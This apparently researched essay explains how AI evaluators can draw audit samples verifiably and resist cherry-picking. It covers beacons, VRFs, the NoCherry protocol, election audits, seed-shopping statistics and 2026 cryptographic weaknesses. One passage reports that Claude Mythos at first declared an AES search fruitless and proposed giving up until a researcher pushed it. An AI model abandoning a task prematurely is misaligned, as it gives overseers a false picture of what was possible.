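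Micali, Rabin and Vadhan solved this problem in 1999 with the verifiable random function. *Verifiable Random Sampling* (Yeoh, Rethinasamy and colleagues, 2026) defines it as three algorithms. The first generates a secret key and a public key. The second takes the secret key and an input *x*, and returns an output *y* with a proof. The third takes the public key, *x*, *y* and the proof, and accepts or rejects. For any public key, even one that a cheater constructed, at most one output per input can have a valid proof. If the keys were generated honestly, someone who has seen the outputs and proofs for many other inputs still can't tell the output for a new input from a random string. A BLS signature works this way, with the signature as the proof and its hash as the output.

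Suppose that a data holder wants to keep about a tenth of 1,000 items out of training and not tell anyone which. They could combine a verifiable random function with a beacon:

1. The holder publishes the public key and a salted fingerprint *c*ᵢ for each item.
2. Later, a beacon emits a value *b*.
3. For each item, the holder applies the function to *c*ᵢ to get *y*ᵢ, then hashes *y*ᵢ, *c*ᵢ and *b* together and reads the result as a fraction between 0 and 1.
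4. An item is held out if its fraction is below 0.1.

*b* and the fingerprints are public, but computing an item's fraction also requires *y*ᵢ, which only the holder of the secret key can compute. If someone asks years later about item 17, the holder publishes *y*₁₇ and its proof, and anyone can then recompute that item's fraction. The other 999 fractions stay hidden as long as nobody can break the function's underlying mathematics.

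The seed needs both the beacon and the key. Without the beacon, the holder could generate keys until one held out the items they wanted. Without the key, anyone could compute the split as soon as *b* appeared. The fingerprints must also come before *b*. Otherwise, the holder could add an item afterwards and reword it until it fell on the side they preferred, which would take about ten attempts if they wanted it held out.

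A drawback is that the number of held-out items varies, usually between about 80 and 120. Taking the 100 lowest fractions would keep the number constant, but the holder could then no longer prove an item's place without revealing others. The holder also knows the whole split once *b* is published. A proof guarantees that an answer is correct, but it can't stop the holder from leaking the split or refusing to answer about an embarrassing item.

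### Quantum sources

Every source so far relies on somebody's random number generator to start with. Quantum physics offers a way to test whether numbers were unpredictable. *Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage* (Kavuri, Palfree and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) describes a public beacon based on such a test. A laser at NIST produces pairs of entangled photons and sends them to two stations about 110 metres apart. While the photons travel, each station randomly chooses one of two ways to measure its photon. It records the result before information about the other station's choice could reach it, even at the speed of light. Over many trials, the results match in a pattern that results fixed in advance could not produce, so nobody can have known them all beforehand.

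The stations run 15 million trials in a minute. The raw results are heavily biased, so computers at the University of Colorado check that they contain at least 820 bits of unpredictability and condense them into 512 almost perfectly uniform bits. The condensing step needs its own random seed, so the university commits to the data and then uses the next drand value as the seed. The steps taken by NIST, the university and drand are recorded on hash chains that include one another's hashes, so no party can rewrite its part undetected. In the first 40 days, 7,434 of 7,454 attempts succeeded. Most took between three and a half and five and a half minutes, but the detectors' cooling system has to recycle once a day, and a request then takes about seven hours.

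The guarantee assumes that nothing travels faster than light, that the measurement choices were independent of the devices, that the clocks and distance measurements were accurate, and that nobody tampered with the recording equipment. Outsiders can't check the last assumption. A corrupt insider could submit simulated results with the right statistics, and the hash chains would still be valid. Even then, the output would depend on a drand value that the insider didn't know when committing the data. NIST's project page describes such experiments as assuring the people who run them, and adds that a quantum computer could in principle convince outsiders too.

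Yeoh and colleagues, who work at JPMorganChase, propose a way to do that. Their complaint about verifiable random functions is that the key fixes every output in advance, so a key holder who colludes with whoever picks the inputs can choose a favourable result. Their protocol produces a fresh result each time:

1. A client hashes the latest block of a blockchain, together with details of the request, and uses the hash to generate a batch of random quantum circuits, which are programs for a quantum computer.
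2. A provider runs the circuits and posts the resulting strings to the blockchain before a deadline.
3. A verifier checks the circuits, the deadline and that there was no earlier answer, then scores the strings.
4. If the score is high enough, the verifier combines the strings with a value that the provider could not have known, such as the hash of the block containing the response, to get a uniform sample.

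The score, for circuits on *n* quantum bits (qubits), is

XEB = 2ⁿ × (average of *p*ᵢ(*z*ᵢ)) − 1,

where *p*ᵢ(*z*ᵢ) is the probability that a perfect quantum computer running circuit *i* would output the string *z*ᵢ that the provider returned. Each circuit favours some strings over others, so a perfect machine scores about 1 and blind guessing scores about 0. A conventional supercomputer could also score well by simulating the circuits, but not before the deadline if they are hard enough.

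The verifier must run that simulation afterwards, which limits how hard the circuits can be to simulate. Yeoh and colleagues suggest that verification could take less than one GPU-hour if the provider ran enough quantum computers in parallel. Existing machines can run such circuits. *Certified randomness amplification by dynamically probing remote random quantum states* (2025) used Quantinuum's 98-qubit Helios processor to run circuits with 64 qubits and 276 two-qubit gates, at a fidelity of 0.586, where 1 is perfect. But that experiment revealed the final measurement instructions only milliseconds before the measurement, whereas Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, which would give a cheat far longer to simulate the circuit. The security proof for the blockchain version assumes that the blockchain's operators timestamp honestly and that random circuits have no structure a cheat could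 exploit, and covers only a restricted class of attackers.

The gain for AI evaluations looks small. With the protocol, the user has to trust a blockchain instead of a beacon's operators. True randomness is no better than the output of a secure pseudorandom generator against anyone with feasible computing power. The protocol's output is also public, so it can't replace the secret key in a private split. A simpler precaution is to hash a NIST pulse together with a drand value from a few minutes later. If someone records the pulse before the drand round, an evaluator would need help from both NIST and 11 drand operators to rig the seed.

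| Source | Whom or what to trust | Delay | Secrecy after the draw | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit-and-reveal | One of the two parties, and neither quits | Two exchanges of messages | None once the strings are public | The strings match the hashes, but not whether there were earlier attempts |
| Delay function | One contributor, and nobody has much faster hardware | Set by the function, such as an hour | None | The whole computation |
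| NIST beacon | NIST | Up to a minute | None | Signature and history, but not randomness |
| drand | Fewer than 11 of 20 operators collude | 3 or 30 seconds | None | Signature, but not whether someone knew it early |
| Verifiable random function with a beacon | The beacon for fairness, the key holder for secrecy | As for the beacon | Until the holder opens an item | Each item the holder opens |
| Entangled photons (Kavuri and colleagues) | The laboratory's equipment and records, with drand as a safeguard | About 4 to 5 minutes, sometimes 7 hours | None | The records, but not the experiment |
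| Quantum circuits (Yeoh and colleagues) | A blockchain, and the difficulty of fast simulation | At least one block, plus the scoring | None | Everything, at the cost of heavy computing |

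## Drawing the sample step by step, and stopping repeated draws

An evaluator needs a rule that turns an unpredictable seed into a list of prompts without leaving the evaluator any choices. They also have to show that they drew only once. Election officials and internet engineers solved much of this problem long before anyone applied their methods to AI.

### Dice, ballots and a committee

A risk-limiting audit checks an election by comparing a random sample of paper ballots with the machine count. *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) calls this an "intelligent" recount. Auditors keep examining ballots until they have strong evidence that a full hand count would confirm the winner. If they never get that evidence, they count every ballot. In November 2026, Texas officials rolled 20 ten-sided dice to start the state's first statewide risk-limiting audit.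 Sixteen states use such audits, according to *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep* (Radcliffe, 2026).

Under the Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2024), most counties must upload a list of all their ballots, the machine's reading of each one, and the hashes of both files by 2 p.m. on the tenth day after the election. On the thirteenth day, members of the public roll a ten-sided die at least 20 times, and the digits seed a SHA-256-based generator that picks the ballots. The order of these steps matters more than the dice. By the time the seed is known, a county can't move a doubtful ballot to a position in the list that the draw will miss, or correct the machine's reading of a ballot that the draw has picked. For the 2025 election, the Colorado Secretary of State's *Notice of Public Meeting to Establish the Risk Limiting Audit Random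 Seed* (2025) invited anyone to roll in Denver or watch on Zoom.

Some election experts wanted to use dice for the whole draw, because people who are uncomfortable with mathematics can watch them being rolled. Calandrino, Halderman and Felten replied in *In Defense of Pseudorandom Sample Selection* that dice are easy to cheat with. An official who doctors one die so that it never lands below 5 knows that precincts like 4,444 and 1,420, whose digits are all below 5, won't be audited. The paper proposes that each interested party roll fifty digits at home and bring them on a sheet in a sealed envelope. A computer combines the sheets into a seed, which a cryptographic generator uses to select the precincts. One honest sheet makes the seed unpredictable, and anyone can rerun the generator to check the selection.

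The seed has to be long enough, though. Rescorla (2009) warned in *On the Security of Election Audits with Low Entropy Randomness* that short seeds give an attacker an advantage. Suppose the seed for a draw of 100 prompts from 1,000 had only two digits. The evaluator could run all 100 possible draws beforehand and put ten bad prompts in the positions that come up least often. More than 70 of the 100 draws would then miss all ten, compared with about 35 for ten arbitrary positions. With 20 digits, there are so many possible draws that no set of positions is noticeably safer than another.

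The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, faces a similar problem every year when it picks ten members of a nominations committee from about 100 volunteers. *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection* (Eastlake, 2004), also known as RFC 3797, sets out a procedure for this. The administrator publishes a numbered list of volunteers, the exact algorithm and the future events that will supply the randomness, such as a particular lottery drawing. Once the lottery numbers are out, anyone can join them into a string, attach a counter and hash the result. The remainder after dividing the first hash by the number of volunteers determines the first member. The next hash is divided by the number of volunteers left, and its remainder selects one of them. In the worked example, which has 25 volunteers, the first remainder is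 16, which selects number 17 because remainders start at zero.

Some of Eastlake's advice comes from past problems. Stock prices turned out to be a poor source because of trading suspensions, mergers and changes in rounding. The last source to report should supply much of the randomness, because someone with even slight influence over it could already have worked out which selection each outcome would produce. Nobody should add or remove a name after the list is published, even if a volunteer turns out to be ineligible, because changing the list's length scrambles every selection. The administrator leaves the name in and skips it if it is drawn. An evaluator who discovers a broken prompt after committing to the pool should likewise leave it in, and explain the fault if the prompt is drawn.

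A public draw also protects the holder from the inspector. NIST's *Unpredictable Sampling* describes a port where officials test one crate of fruit, find a pest and block the whole shipment, then admit that an anonymous caller told them which crate to open. An AI auditor who wants to please the holder's commercial rival might likewise want to find the worst prompts in a pool and present them as typical.

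### The NoCherry protocol

NoCherry, the protocol from Karamuk and colleagues, applies the same pattern to private test sets, with a beacon in place of the dice. It supplies the audit step for PeerBench, the community-run platform that *Benchmarking is Broken* proposes. The researchers contrast it with TRUCE, an earlier system in which the auditor chooses which committed items to open, so third parties can't check that the choice was random. For a pool of 1,000 prompts, NoCherry works as follows:

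1. The evaluator picks a random 32-byte salt for each prompt and hashes it together with the prompt's own hash.
2. The evaluator lists the 1,000 results in a commitment, adds the share of prompts to open (say 10%), the selection method and the number of the current drand round, and signs it. That round is the anchor round.
3. The evaluator sends the commitment to several servers with independent operators. Each server checks the signature and records the arrival time. It rejects the commitment if the beacon value two rounds after the anchor is already out, or due within a second.
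4. When that value appears, each server uses it to compute the sample. It sends back a signed receipt with the commitment, the arrival time, the beacon value and the list of selected prompts.
5. The evaluator publishes the selected prompts with their salts.
6. Anyone can now check the signatures and times, recompute the sample and confirm that each published prompt matches its hash. A selected prompt that is missing counts as a failure.

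The last step works offline, even if the servers have since shut down. The servers receive only salted hashes, which reveal nothing about the wording of the 900 prompts that stay secret.

For a finished pool, the evaluator would normally choose batch mode, which selects an exact number of prompts. A keyed hash turns the beacon value and the commitment into a seed, and the seed into a stream of 64-bit numbers. A partial Fisher–Yates shuffle uses these numbers to swap a random prompt from the pool of 1,000 into first place, then a random one of the remaining 999 into second place, and stops once 100 places are filled.

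In per-item mode, each prompt gets its own 64-bit number, computed from the beacon value, the commitment and the prompt's salted hash. The evaluator must open the prompt if its number falls in the lowest tenth of the range. Rivest (2008), in *A “Sum of Square Roots” (SSR) Pseudorandom Sampling Method For Election Audits*, proposed much the same method for elections. A formula gives each precinct a number between 0 and 1, and every precinct at or below 0.05 is audited. The sample size varies in per-item mode, but the mode suits an evaluator who registers prompts one at a time as they write them.

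2⁶⁴ is not a multiple of 1,000, so choosing among 1,000 prompts by taking the remainder of a 64-bit number would make some positions slightly more likely than others. NoCherry uses rejection sampling, discarding the few numbers that cause the imbalance and taking the next one in the stream. The bias would have been less than one part in 10¹⁵, and an earlier draft, NoCherry's *Commit-Reveal Service Specification*, did not remove it. The draft gives a more practical reason for specifying the algorithm: Python and JavaScript have different built-in generators, so an auditor who used the wrong language would get a different sample from the same seed.

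Karamuk and colleagues assume that the hash function, the signatures and the keyed hash are secure, that fewer drand operators collude than would be needed to compute a value early, and that at least one of the required servers honestly reports when the commitment arrived. They sketch arguments for their security claims rather than proving them in full.

The arrival time looks like the weakest point. A server that colludes with the evaluator can wait for the beacon value, accept a pool arranged to suit that value, and record an earlier time. According to NoCherry's draft specification, the beacon would limit such backdating to about three seconds. Karamuk and colleagues no longer claim this, and accept that nobody could detect the backdating from a single receipt. They propose that whoever relies on the audit name several servers beforehand and demand a receipt from each, so that backdating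 would work only if every server recorded a false time.

The procedure takes very little computing time. On a laptop, salting and committing 100,000 items took 200 milliseconds. Checking a receipt took 119 milliseconds in batch mode and 239 in per-item mode. The commitment takes up about 67 bytes per item, or 6.7 megabytes in all, and its size would be the limiting factor for much larger pools.

If several servers each use the next drand value to appear, they could produce different samples, and the evaluator could show whichever one they preferred. drand's faster network emits a value every three seconds, so a commitment might reach one server just before a value and another just after. Karamuk and colleagues tested this by sending the same commitment to three servers, with delays of up to three seconds between the first and the last. Without an anchor round, the servers split between two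 rounds in 211 of 420 trials, and the samples differed in 208 of those. With an anchor round, the servers accepted 807 of 1,890 submissions, and all 807 used the same round relative to their anchor. The researchers had deliberately delayed most of the rejected submissions.

An honest evaluator with a slow connection can also miss the deadline. Someone who works out the anchor round from their computer's clock has two to five seconds to reach every server. In the trials that used this method, 126 of 140 commitments reached all three servers in time.

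These experiments ran on a local testbed with an earlier version of the software, and nobody had deployed the current version in production when the paper appeared in November 2026. The planned deployment is a video benchmark that several institutions will run jointly on PeerBench. Each institution will commit to its test cases and the models' responses, then open the ones the beacon selects.

### Drawing again until the sample is clean

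The 35% chance that ten bad prompts in 1,000 all escape a draw of 100 is a product of ten fractions. The first bad prompt escapes if it is one of the 900 that stay secret, the next if it is one of the other 899, and so on:

(900/1000) × (899/999) × … × (891/991) ≈ 0.35.

A larger draw would find more, but developers can train on any prompt that becomes public. Even at 10% a time, seven audits of the same pool would reveal about half of it.

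An evaluator who dislikes these odds can simply draw again. They could make five commitments to the same prompts, each with new salts, register them all, and publish only the receipt with the best sample. If one draw catches them with probability *P*, then *g* independent draws all catch them with probability *P*ᵍ, and they get at least one clean sample with probability

1 − *P*ᵍ.

With ten bad prompts, *P* is 0.65, so the chance that at least one of five draws contains none of them is 1 − 0.65⁵, or 0.88. Eleven draws raise it to 99%. With fifty bad prompts, five draws raise the evaluator's chance of hiding them from 0.45% to only 2.2%, but the evaluator can keep drawing. Hiding all fifty would take about 220 commitments on average. At the speeds Karamuk and colleagues measured, a laptop could prepare that many in less than a second, and all of them could use the same beacon round.

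Cryptographers call this grinding. NoCherry's draft specification only made it visible. Each receipt showed how many commitments the evaluator's signing key had registered in the past hour and month, and readers had to interpret those counts themselves.

The later version allows one commitment per name. A name consists of the evaluator's public key, a title for the series of audits and a sequence number. A server refuses to register a different commitment under a name it already has. The people who will rely on the audit fix the name and the list of servers beforehand, and accept only a commitment with a receipt from every server. If at least one of those servers follows the rule, no more than one commitment can collect all the receipts, even if the other servers help the evaluator cheat. An evaluator who registers one commitment with some honest servers and another with the other honest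 ones cannot get a full set of receipts for either.

The evaluator might also abandon a draw they dislike. They see the sample as soon as the beacon value appears, and can then claim that a server never replied and ask to start again under a new name. This is like refusing to reveal in a two-party coin toss. To catch it, the people relying on the audit ask every server directly what it registered under the agreed name. If any server has a commitment with the evaluator's signature, that commitment counts as the audit, and the audit fails unless the evaluator can produce all the receipts and prompts. A new name is acceptable only if every server answers and none has a commitment under the old one. Under this rule, a real fault at one server fails even an honest evaluator's audit. Using a later beacon round would leave more time and make such failures rarer.

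These measures don't protect people who accept any name or any key. Anyone can generate more keys, so an evaluator could run 220 audits under 220 keys and publicise only the one that went well. Cryptography can prove that two messages came from the same key, but not that two keys belong to different organisations. PeerBench plans to solve this by inviting institutions and giving each one node, so the protection depends on the organisers knowing whom they invite.

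Penalties are a poor substitute for a limit on the number of draws. Karamuk and colleagues consider an evaluator with one bad prompt, who gains *G* by hiding it and loses *R* if the audit exposes it. With a single draw of 10% of the prompts, the evaluator expects no gain from hiding the prompt as long as *R* is at least nine times *G*. If the evaluator can secretly draw five times and choose which sample to report, the audit exposes the prompt only when all five draws select it. That happens once in 100,000 times, so *R* would have to be at least 99,999 times *G*.

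A timestamp has the same weakness. A funding proposal on the donation site Manifund describes PRML, a format for fixing the terms of an AI evaluation in advance. Before running the test, the developer writes the pass mark, metric, dataset and seed into a small file and hashes it, and an independent authority timestamps the hash. The proposal's author claims only that this proves "the bar was locked first". A developer could still timestamp fifty files with different seeds and later show only the one that passed, unless everyone could see the other 49. Even so, PRML would improve on current practice. The proposal cites a count by the Evaluation Cards project, which offers benchmark authors a field for preregistration and found it filled in for 0.0% of 635 benchmarks.

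### Shopping for a lucky split

A developer who chooses the seed for a held-out split has a different motive, which is to get a high score, but can use the same method. Suppose a model can answer 80% of the questions in a very large pool, and the developer tests it on 500 of them. The standard deviation of the score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.8 percentage points. The best of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing the best of 100 seeds adds about 4.5 points to the score. Choosing the best of a million would add about 8. If the pool has only 1,000 questions, the possible test sets overlap more, and choosing the best of 100 seeds adds about 3 points.

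The search takes almost no compute when the model is already trained. The developer runs the model once on the whole pool, records which answers were right, and recalculates the average for as many splits as they like. The search takes much more compute if every split also changes the training data, because the developer has to retrain the model for each one.

The choice of split matters most when the test set is tiny. *Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions* (2026) evaluates a planning method in three domains with five to ten problems each, and holds out a fifth of them. By coincidence, seeds 42 and 456 selected the same held-out problems, so the 1.5-point difference between their scores came only from randomness in training. Seed 123 selected different problems, and the score changed by 11.0 points. This is an extreme case, with one or two test problems in each domain, but it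 separates the effect of the split from that of training randomness unusually clearly.

Most other measurements concern the training seed, which sets, for example, a model's starting weights and the order of its training data. A developer can also select this seed by training several times and reporting the best result. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured the gain on nearly 2,000 tabular datasets using AUC, a score where guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. For random forests, which combine many randomised decision trees, choosing the best of ten seeds added 0.016 on average and the best of 100 added 0.026. The gain was zero for logistic regression, which produces the same model whatever the seed.

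The size of the effect depends on the set-up, and Roth found a gain of 0.045 from ten seeds in another experiment. The effect also shrinks with more data. The best of ten seeds added 0.137 with 50 rows, 0.059 with 2,000 and 0.007 with 5,000. Roth concludes that the gain vanishes by 5,000 rows, but the figures for 5,000 and above come from a smaller group of datasets, which may explain part of the sudden drop.

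For language models, the training seed can determine whether a method seems to work. *Phantom Gains* (2026) tests self-improvement methods on the same 175 problems with three seeds. With one seed, after training with a method based on majority voting, the model solved 20 new problems and failed 11 that it used to solve. The other two seeds produced 19 gains and 29 losses, and 18 gains and 24 losses. A developer who ran only the first seed would have reported progress in good faith. Another method, STaR, produced a net gain with all three seeds.

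The error bars in most papers usually measure variation from the choice of test questions, not variation between training runs, which *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found to be about twice as large. *The FID Lottery* (2026) reports a similar problem with image generators. FID, a standard measure of image quality, varies only about a quarter as much when new images are generated from one trained model as it does when the training seed varies too.

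Standard significance tests don't catch deliberate seed-picking either. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) simulates a researcher who picks seeds to make a worthless method look better than its rival. A paired t-test, which should give about 50 false positives in 1,000 trials, gave between 141 and 191. A cruder test based on standard deviations gave between 345 and 402.

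*torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) criticised computer vision papers for reporting a single run without checking how much the seed affected the result. *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) considers it safe to pick the best seed if developers treat the seed like any other setting, choose it on validation data, and take the final score from a separate test set. The problem arises when developers use the same items to choose the seed and calculate the score.

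If a beacon value seeds the split, the developer can't choose the seed. If they want several splits, to show how much the score varies, they can hash the value with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, as in Eastlake's procedure, and report every result. They also have to fix the order of the items, the size of the test set and the rules for excluding faulty questions before the value is published. Otherwise, someone could try different versions of these until they got a score they liked, even though nobody could influence the seed.

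### A fair draw from the wrong pool

All these checks start from the pool the evaluator committed to, and as Karamuk and colleagues acknowledge, they can't show that it was the right one. An evaluator can leave out awkward prompts or pad the pool with harmless ones. If they add 9,000 harmless prompts to a pool with ten bad ones and still open 100, the chance that none of the ten is opened rises from 35% to 90%.

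Elections have the same problem, but officials can check the list of ballots against the physical ballots, whereas nobody can count the prompts that an evaluator should have written. The Colorado Secretary of State requires counties to keep the list independently of the voting system, confirm that the number of ballot cards on it matches the number of records in the machines, and store the ballots in sealed containers with an unbroken record of who handled them.

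NoCherry does detect one kind of false pool. If an evaluator commits to hashes for prompts that don't exist yet, planning to write good ones later, they will have nothing to open when the beacon selects one. Registering each prompt as soon as it is written would help a little more, because the servers' lists would make it harder to drop a prompt quietly later. It would not help with prompts the evaluator chose not to register.

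## What the guarantee assumes about mathematics, and how AI is testing it

An evaluator who follows NoCherry relies on several mathematical problems being hard, but nobody has proved that any of them is. Different parts of the procedure depend on different problems, so a new attack could break one part and leave the others intact.

### What would fail if each part broke

| Part | Assumption | What someone could do if it failed |
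|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Nobody can find two inputs with the same hash, or work back from a hash to its input | Swap a bad prompt for a harmless one after the draw, or learn the wording of secret prompts |
| Generator | A keyed hash or block cipher looks random to anyone without the key | Arrange a pool so that the draw misses the bad prompts more often than chance |
| Receipts | Nobody can forge a server's signature | Backdate a commitment |
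| drand | Nobody can compute the signing key from the public key | Compute every future draw |
| Private split | Nobody can compute the holder's secret key from the public key | List every held-out item |

The commitment and the generator need only hash functions and ciphers, which scramble bits over many rounds and have little mathematical structure to exploit. Signatures need more structure, because the public key has to let people check a signature without letting them make one. Most software now gets that structure from elliptic curves, which are sets of points with a rule for adding two points to get a third. Adding a point to itself *x* times is quick even for an enormous *x*, but recovering *x* from the result seems to be very hard. A server would typically sign its receipts with an elliptic-curve scheme such as Ed25519. drand's BLS signatures need a special kind of curve with a pairing,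 a function that lets anyone check that the same secret number multiplied two different points.

Anyone who could recover *x* from drand's public key would have the signing key without corrupting any operators. Replacing the operators' shares wouldn't stop them, because it doesn't change that key.

Breaking the curve would damage some old draws more than others. A beacon value that nobody could predict in 2026 was a fair seed, even if someone breaks the curve in 2028. Old receipts would become much less useful, because a forged receipt dated 2026 would look just like a real one unless somebody had kept an independent record of the original. Private splits would be damaged most. The holder has already published the public key, the fingerprints and the beacon value, so anyone who computed the secret key could work out the whole split years later, and a developer who had the items could train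 on the held-out ones.

### The attacks of July 2026

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found with little human help. Each cost about $100,000 in computing.

One is on HAWK, a candidate in a NIST contest for digital signatures that could withstand quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. In about 60 hours, Mythos found a way to exploit a symmetry in its lattice, the many-dimensional grid of points behind its keys. The expected number of operations needed to break the smallest version fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions are still impractical to break. Doubling the key size would restore the lost security, but HAWK's main attraction was its small keys. The attack affected no working system because HAWK is still a candidate.

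The other attack is on a weakened AES-128 with 7 of the cipher's 10 rounds. It is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier attack, but the attacker must first get the target to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ chosen inputs under one secret key, which is infeasible in practice. The attack matters even less for a public draw, because picking 100 prompts takes only about a hundred 64-bit numbers, which AES could produce by encrypting 50 blocks, and the key becomes public anyway.

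Mythos also recovered keys for 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices, in under an hour on a desktop computer. It improved known attacks less than tenfold on SHA-1, an old hash function, and on Salsa20, the predecessor of ChaCha20.

A long seed leaves room for much bigger advances than these. An 800-fold speedup takes less than 10 bits off a seed's strength. Even an attack as good as the one on HAWK, which halved the effective key length, would leave a 256-bit seed with 128 bits of strength, still enough to make a search infeasible. This is a good reason to use 256 bits, although a long seed wouldn't help against an attack that bypassed it.

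An AI search that finds nothing is weak evidence that no attack exists. In the first AES runs, the model concluded that there was nothing to find and proposed switching to another cipher. It made progress only after a researcher told it that models give up too early. Two researchers also spent nearly a month checking a method that Mythos had found in a week before they were confident in it.

### The warnings of December 2026

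On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged the owners of national security systems to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, which uses problems that quantum computers are not expected to solve. Sabin (2026) reported in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that frontier AI companies had privately warned the government. Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while they were testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, not in anyone's software. The companies said that NIST's post-quantum standards were unaffected and that the public faced no immediate threat, but they did not name the affected algorithms.

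Outside experts have tried to work out which cryptographic systems are at risk. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, by the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda (2026), concludes that 256-bit elliptic curves, including the one behind Ed25519, are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". The NSA told organisations to look for uses of elliptic curves other than two larger ones, and of pairing-based cryptography, which mostly uses groups of about 256 bits. It did not list RSA, the older method based on factoring, and accepted it as a stopgap. Valsorda also infers that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because the agencies mentioned no advance in building quantum computers.

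Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less confident. The NSA's earlier guidance already specified RSA and the larger curve P-384, so the agency would probably have published the same list without any new attack. Hurst suspects that it mainly wants slow organisations to start work before they have to. The two agree on replacing the old methods soon.

Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, had been briefed on the discovery. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a post in which he told readers to assume the discovery affects "anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography". Cloudflare was one of drand's founding operators, but Prince was writing about encryption in general and did not mention the beacon.

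The warnings became more specific on 6 December. According to CoinLab's *EF warns BN254 is insecure, urges Tornado Cash users to exit* (2026), researchers at the Ethereum Foundation said people should now treat BN254, a pairing curve, as insecure even against attackers without a quantum computer. EconoTimes' *Buterin Flags Nation-State Risk to Ethereum Validator Signatures* (2026) reports that Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, thinks nation-states may be able to break another pairing curve, BLS12-381.

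These statements make Valsorda's reading more plausible for pairing curves. They are weaker evidence about Ed25519, because a pairing also lets attackers turn the problem on the curve into a discrete logarithm problem in an ordinary number system, where faster methods exist.

drand's main networks also use BLS12-381. If Buterin is right, a well-funded attacker may be able to compute drand's future values, or may soon be able to. That is an inference from a remark about Ethereum, and nobody has reported an attack on drand. Its operators do not appear to have commented publicly by 6 December.

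The inference matters more for AI evaluations than for most uses of a beacon, because Anthropic and OpenAI know what the weaknesses are, and evaluators use random draws to test the two companies' models. There's no sign that either company would use the findings to predict a draw, and both say they have restricted access to them. But a beacon is meant to be trusted without taking a developer's word for this.

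### A standard with a suspected trapdoor

Outsiders have faced a secret weakness before, in a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. The NSA had promoted it, and NIST included it in a standard published in 2006. It uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, *P* and *Q*. At each step it takes a secret number *r*, outputs most of the *x*-coordinate of *rQ*, and keeps the *x*-coordinate of *rP* as its next internal state.

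In 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out that whoever chose the points might know a number *e* for which *P* = *eQ*. That person could try all 65,536 values of the 16 bits missing from the output, recover *rQ* and multiply it by *e*. The result is

*e*(*rQ*) = *r*(*eQ*) = *rP*,

which gives the next state and therefore all later output. In 2013, newspapers reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden pointed to a deliberate NSA weakness, and NIST withdrew the generator the next year. Nobody has shown publicly that the agency kept *e*.

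In a NoCherry audit, a flawed generator could do the most harm if it produced the salts. The evaluator publishes a 32-byte salt with each opened prompt. If the salts came from Dual_EC_DRBG, the owner of *e* could use a single salt to compute the ones that followed, and then check guesses about the wording of secret prompts. Predicting Python's default generator, the Mersenne Twister, doesn't require a trapdoor. A hundred salts contain 25,600 bits, more than the 19,937 bits of its internal state, and anyone can recover that state from them by solving linear equations.

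Designers now avoid suspicion by using constants they could not have chosen freely. For example, the constants in the hash function SHA-256 come from the square and cube roots of prime numbers. In *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026) apply the same "nothing-up-my-sleeve" principle to the random numbers that an auditor and a developer share, and suggest taking these numbers from a public event such as a lottery.

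### Replacing the weak parts

Receipts are the easiest part to fix, because a server can sign them with only a hash function. In the simplest scheme, which Leslie Lamport invented in the 1970s, the server picks 256 pairs of random strings and publishes the hash of every string. To sign a receipt, it hashes the receipt to 256 bits and reveals one string from each pair, the left one for a 0 and the right one for a 1. To forge a different receipt, someone would have to find strings the server never revealed. Each key can sign only one receipt, but NIST's SLH-DSA standard extends the idea so one key can sign many messages.

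The large size of these signatures, 8 kilobytes in Lamport's scheme, hardly matters here because the commitment for 1,000 prompts already takes up about 67 kilobytes.

The NSA's preferred replacement is ML-DSA, which has smaller signatures and relies on lattices. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic published a separate result on lattices just before the NSA's warning. The result gives no practical attack, but it left Anthropic "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics of ML-DSA over the long run. Valsorda calls the result completely theoretical and finds it reassuring that the AI companies looked and found nothing worse. Still, a hash-based signature seems the better choice for receipts, because the commitment already depends on a hash function.

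Software projects disagree about how long to wait before replacing their signatures. In the *Joint statement on post-quantum signature prioritization* (2026), a group of Bitcoin developers made new signatures their top priority while knowing of no concrete attack. *A Statement on Replacing Ed25519, and on Quantum-Secure polyproto* (bitfl0wer, 2026) rules out immediately replacing Ed25519 in a messaging protocol. The project plans to adopt quantum-secure cryptography anyway, but would make replacing Ed25519 its first priority only if someone proved it insecure. An evaluator has less reason to wait than either project, because each audit can start with new keys. The people who rely on the audit must also stop accepting the old signatures, or a forger will keep using the old scheme.

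The beacon is harder to replace. drand needs a scheme with only one valid signature per message, so that the operators cannot choose the output. ML-DSA allows many valid signatures per message, so a signer could generate a thousand and publish the one whose output they prefer.

A hash chain avoids this problem. An operator picks a secret string, hashes it a million times and publishes the final result. Each day the operator reveals the string one step further back, and anyone can check it by hashing it once. The operator can't change any value after publishing the final result, and outsiders can't predict the next one without inverting the hash. But the operator knows the whole sequence, so a draw should combine several operators' chains.

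### Mixing several sources

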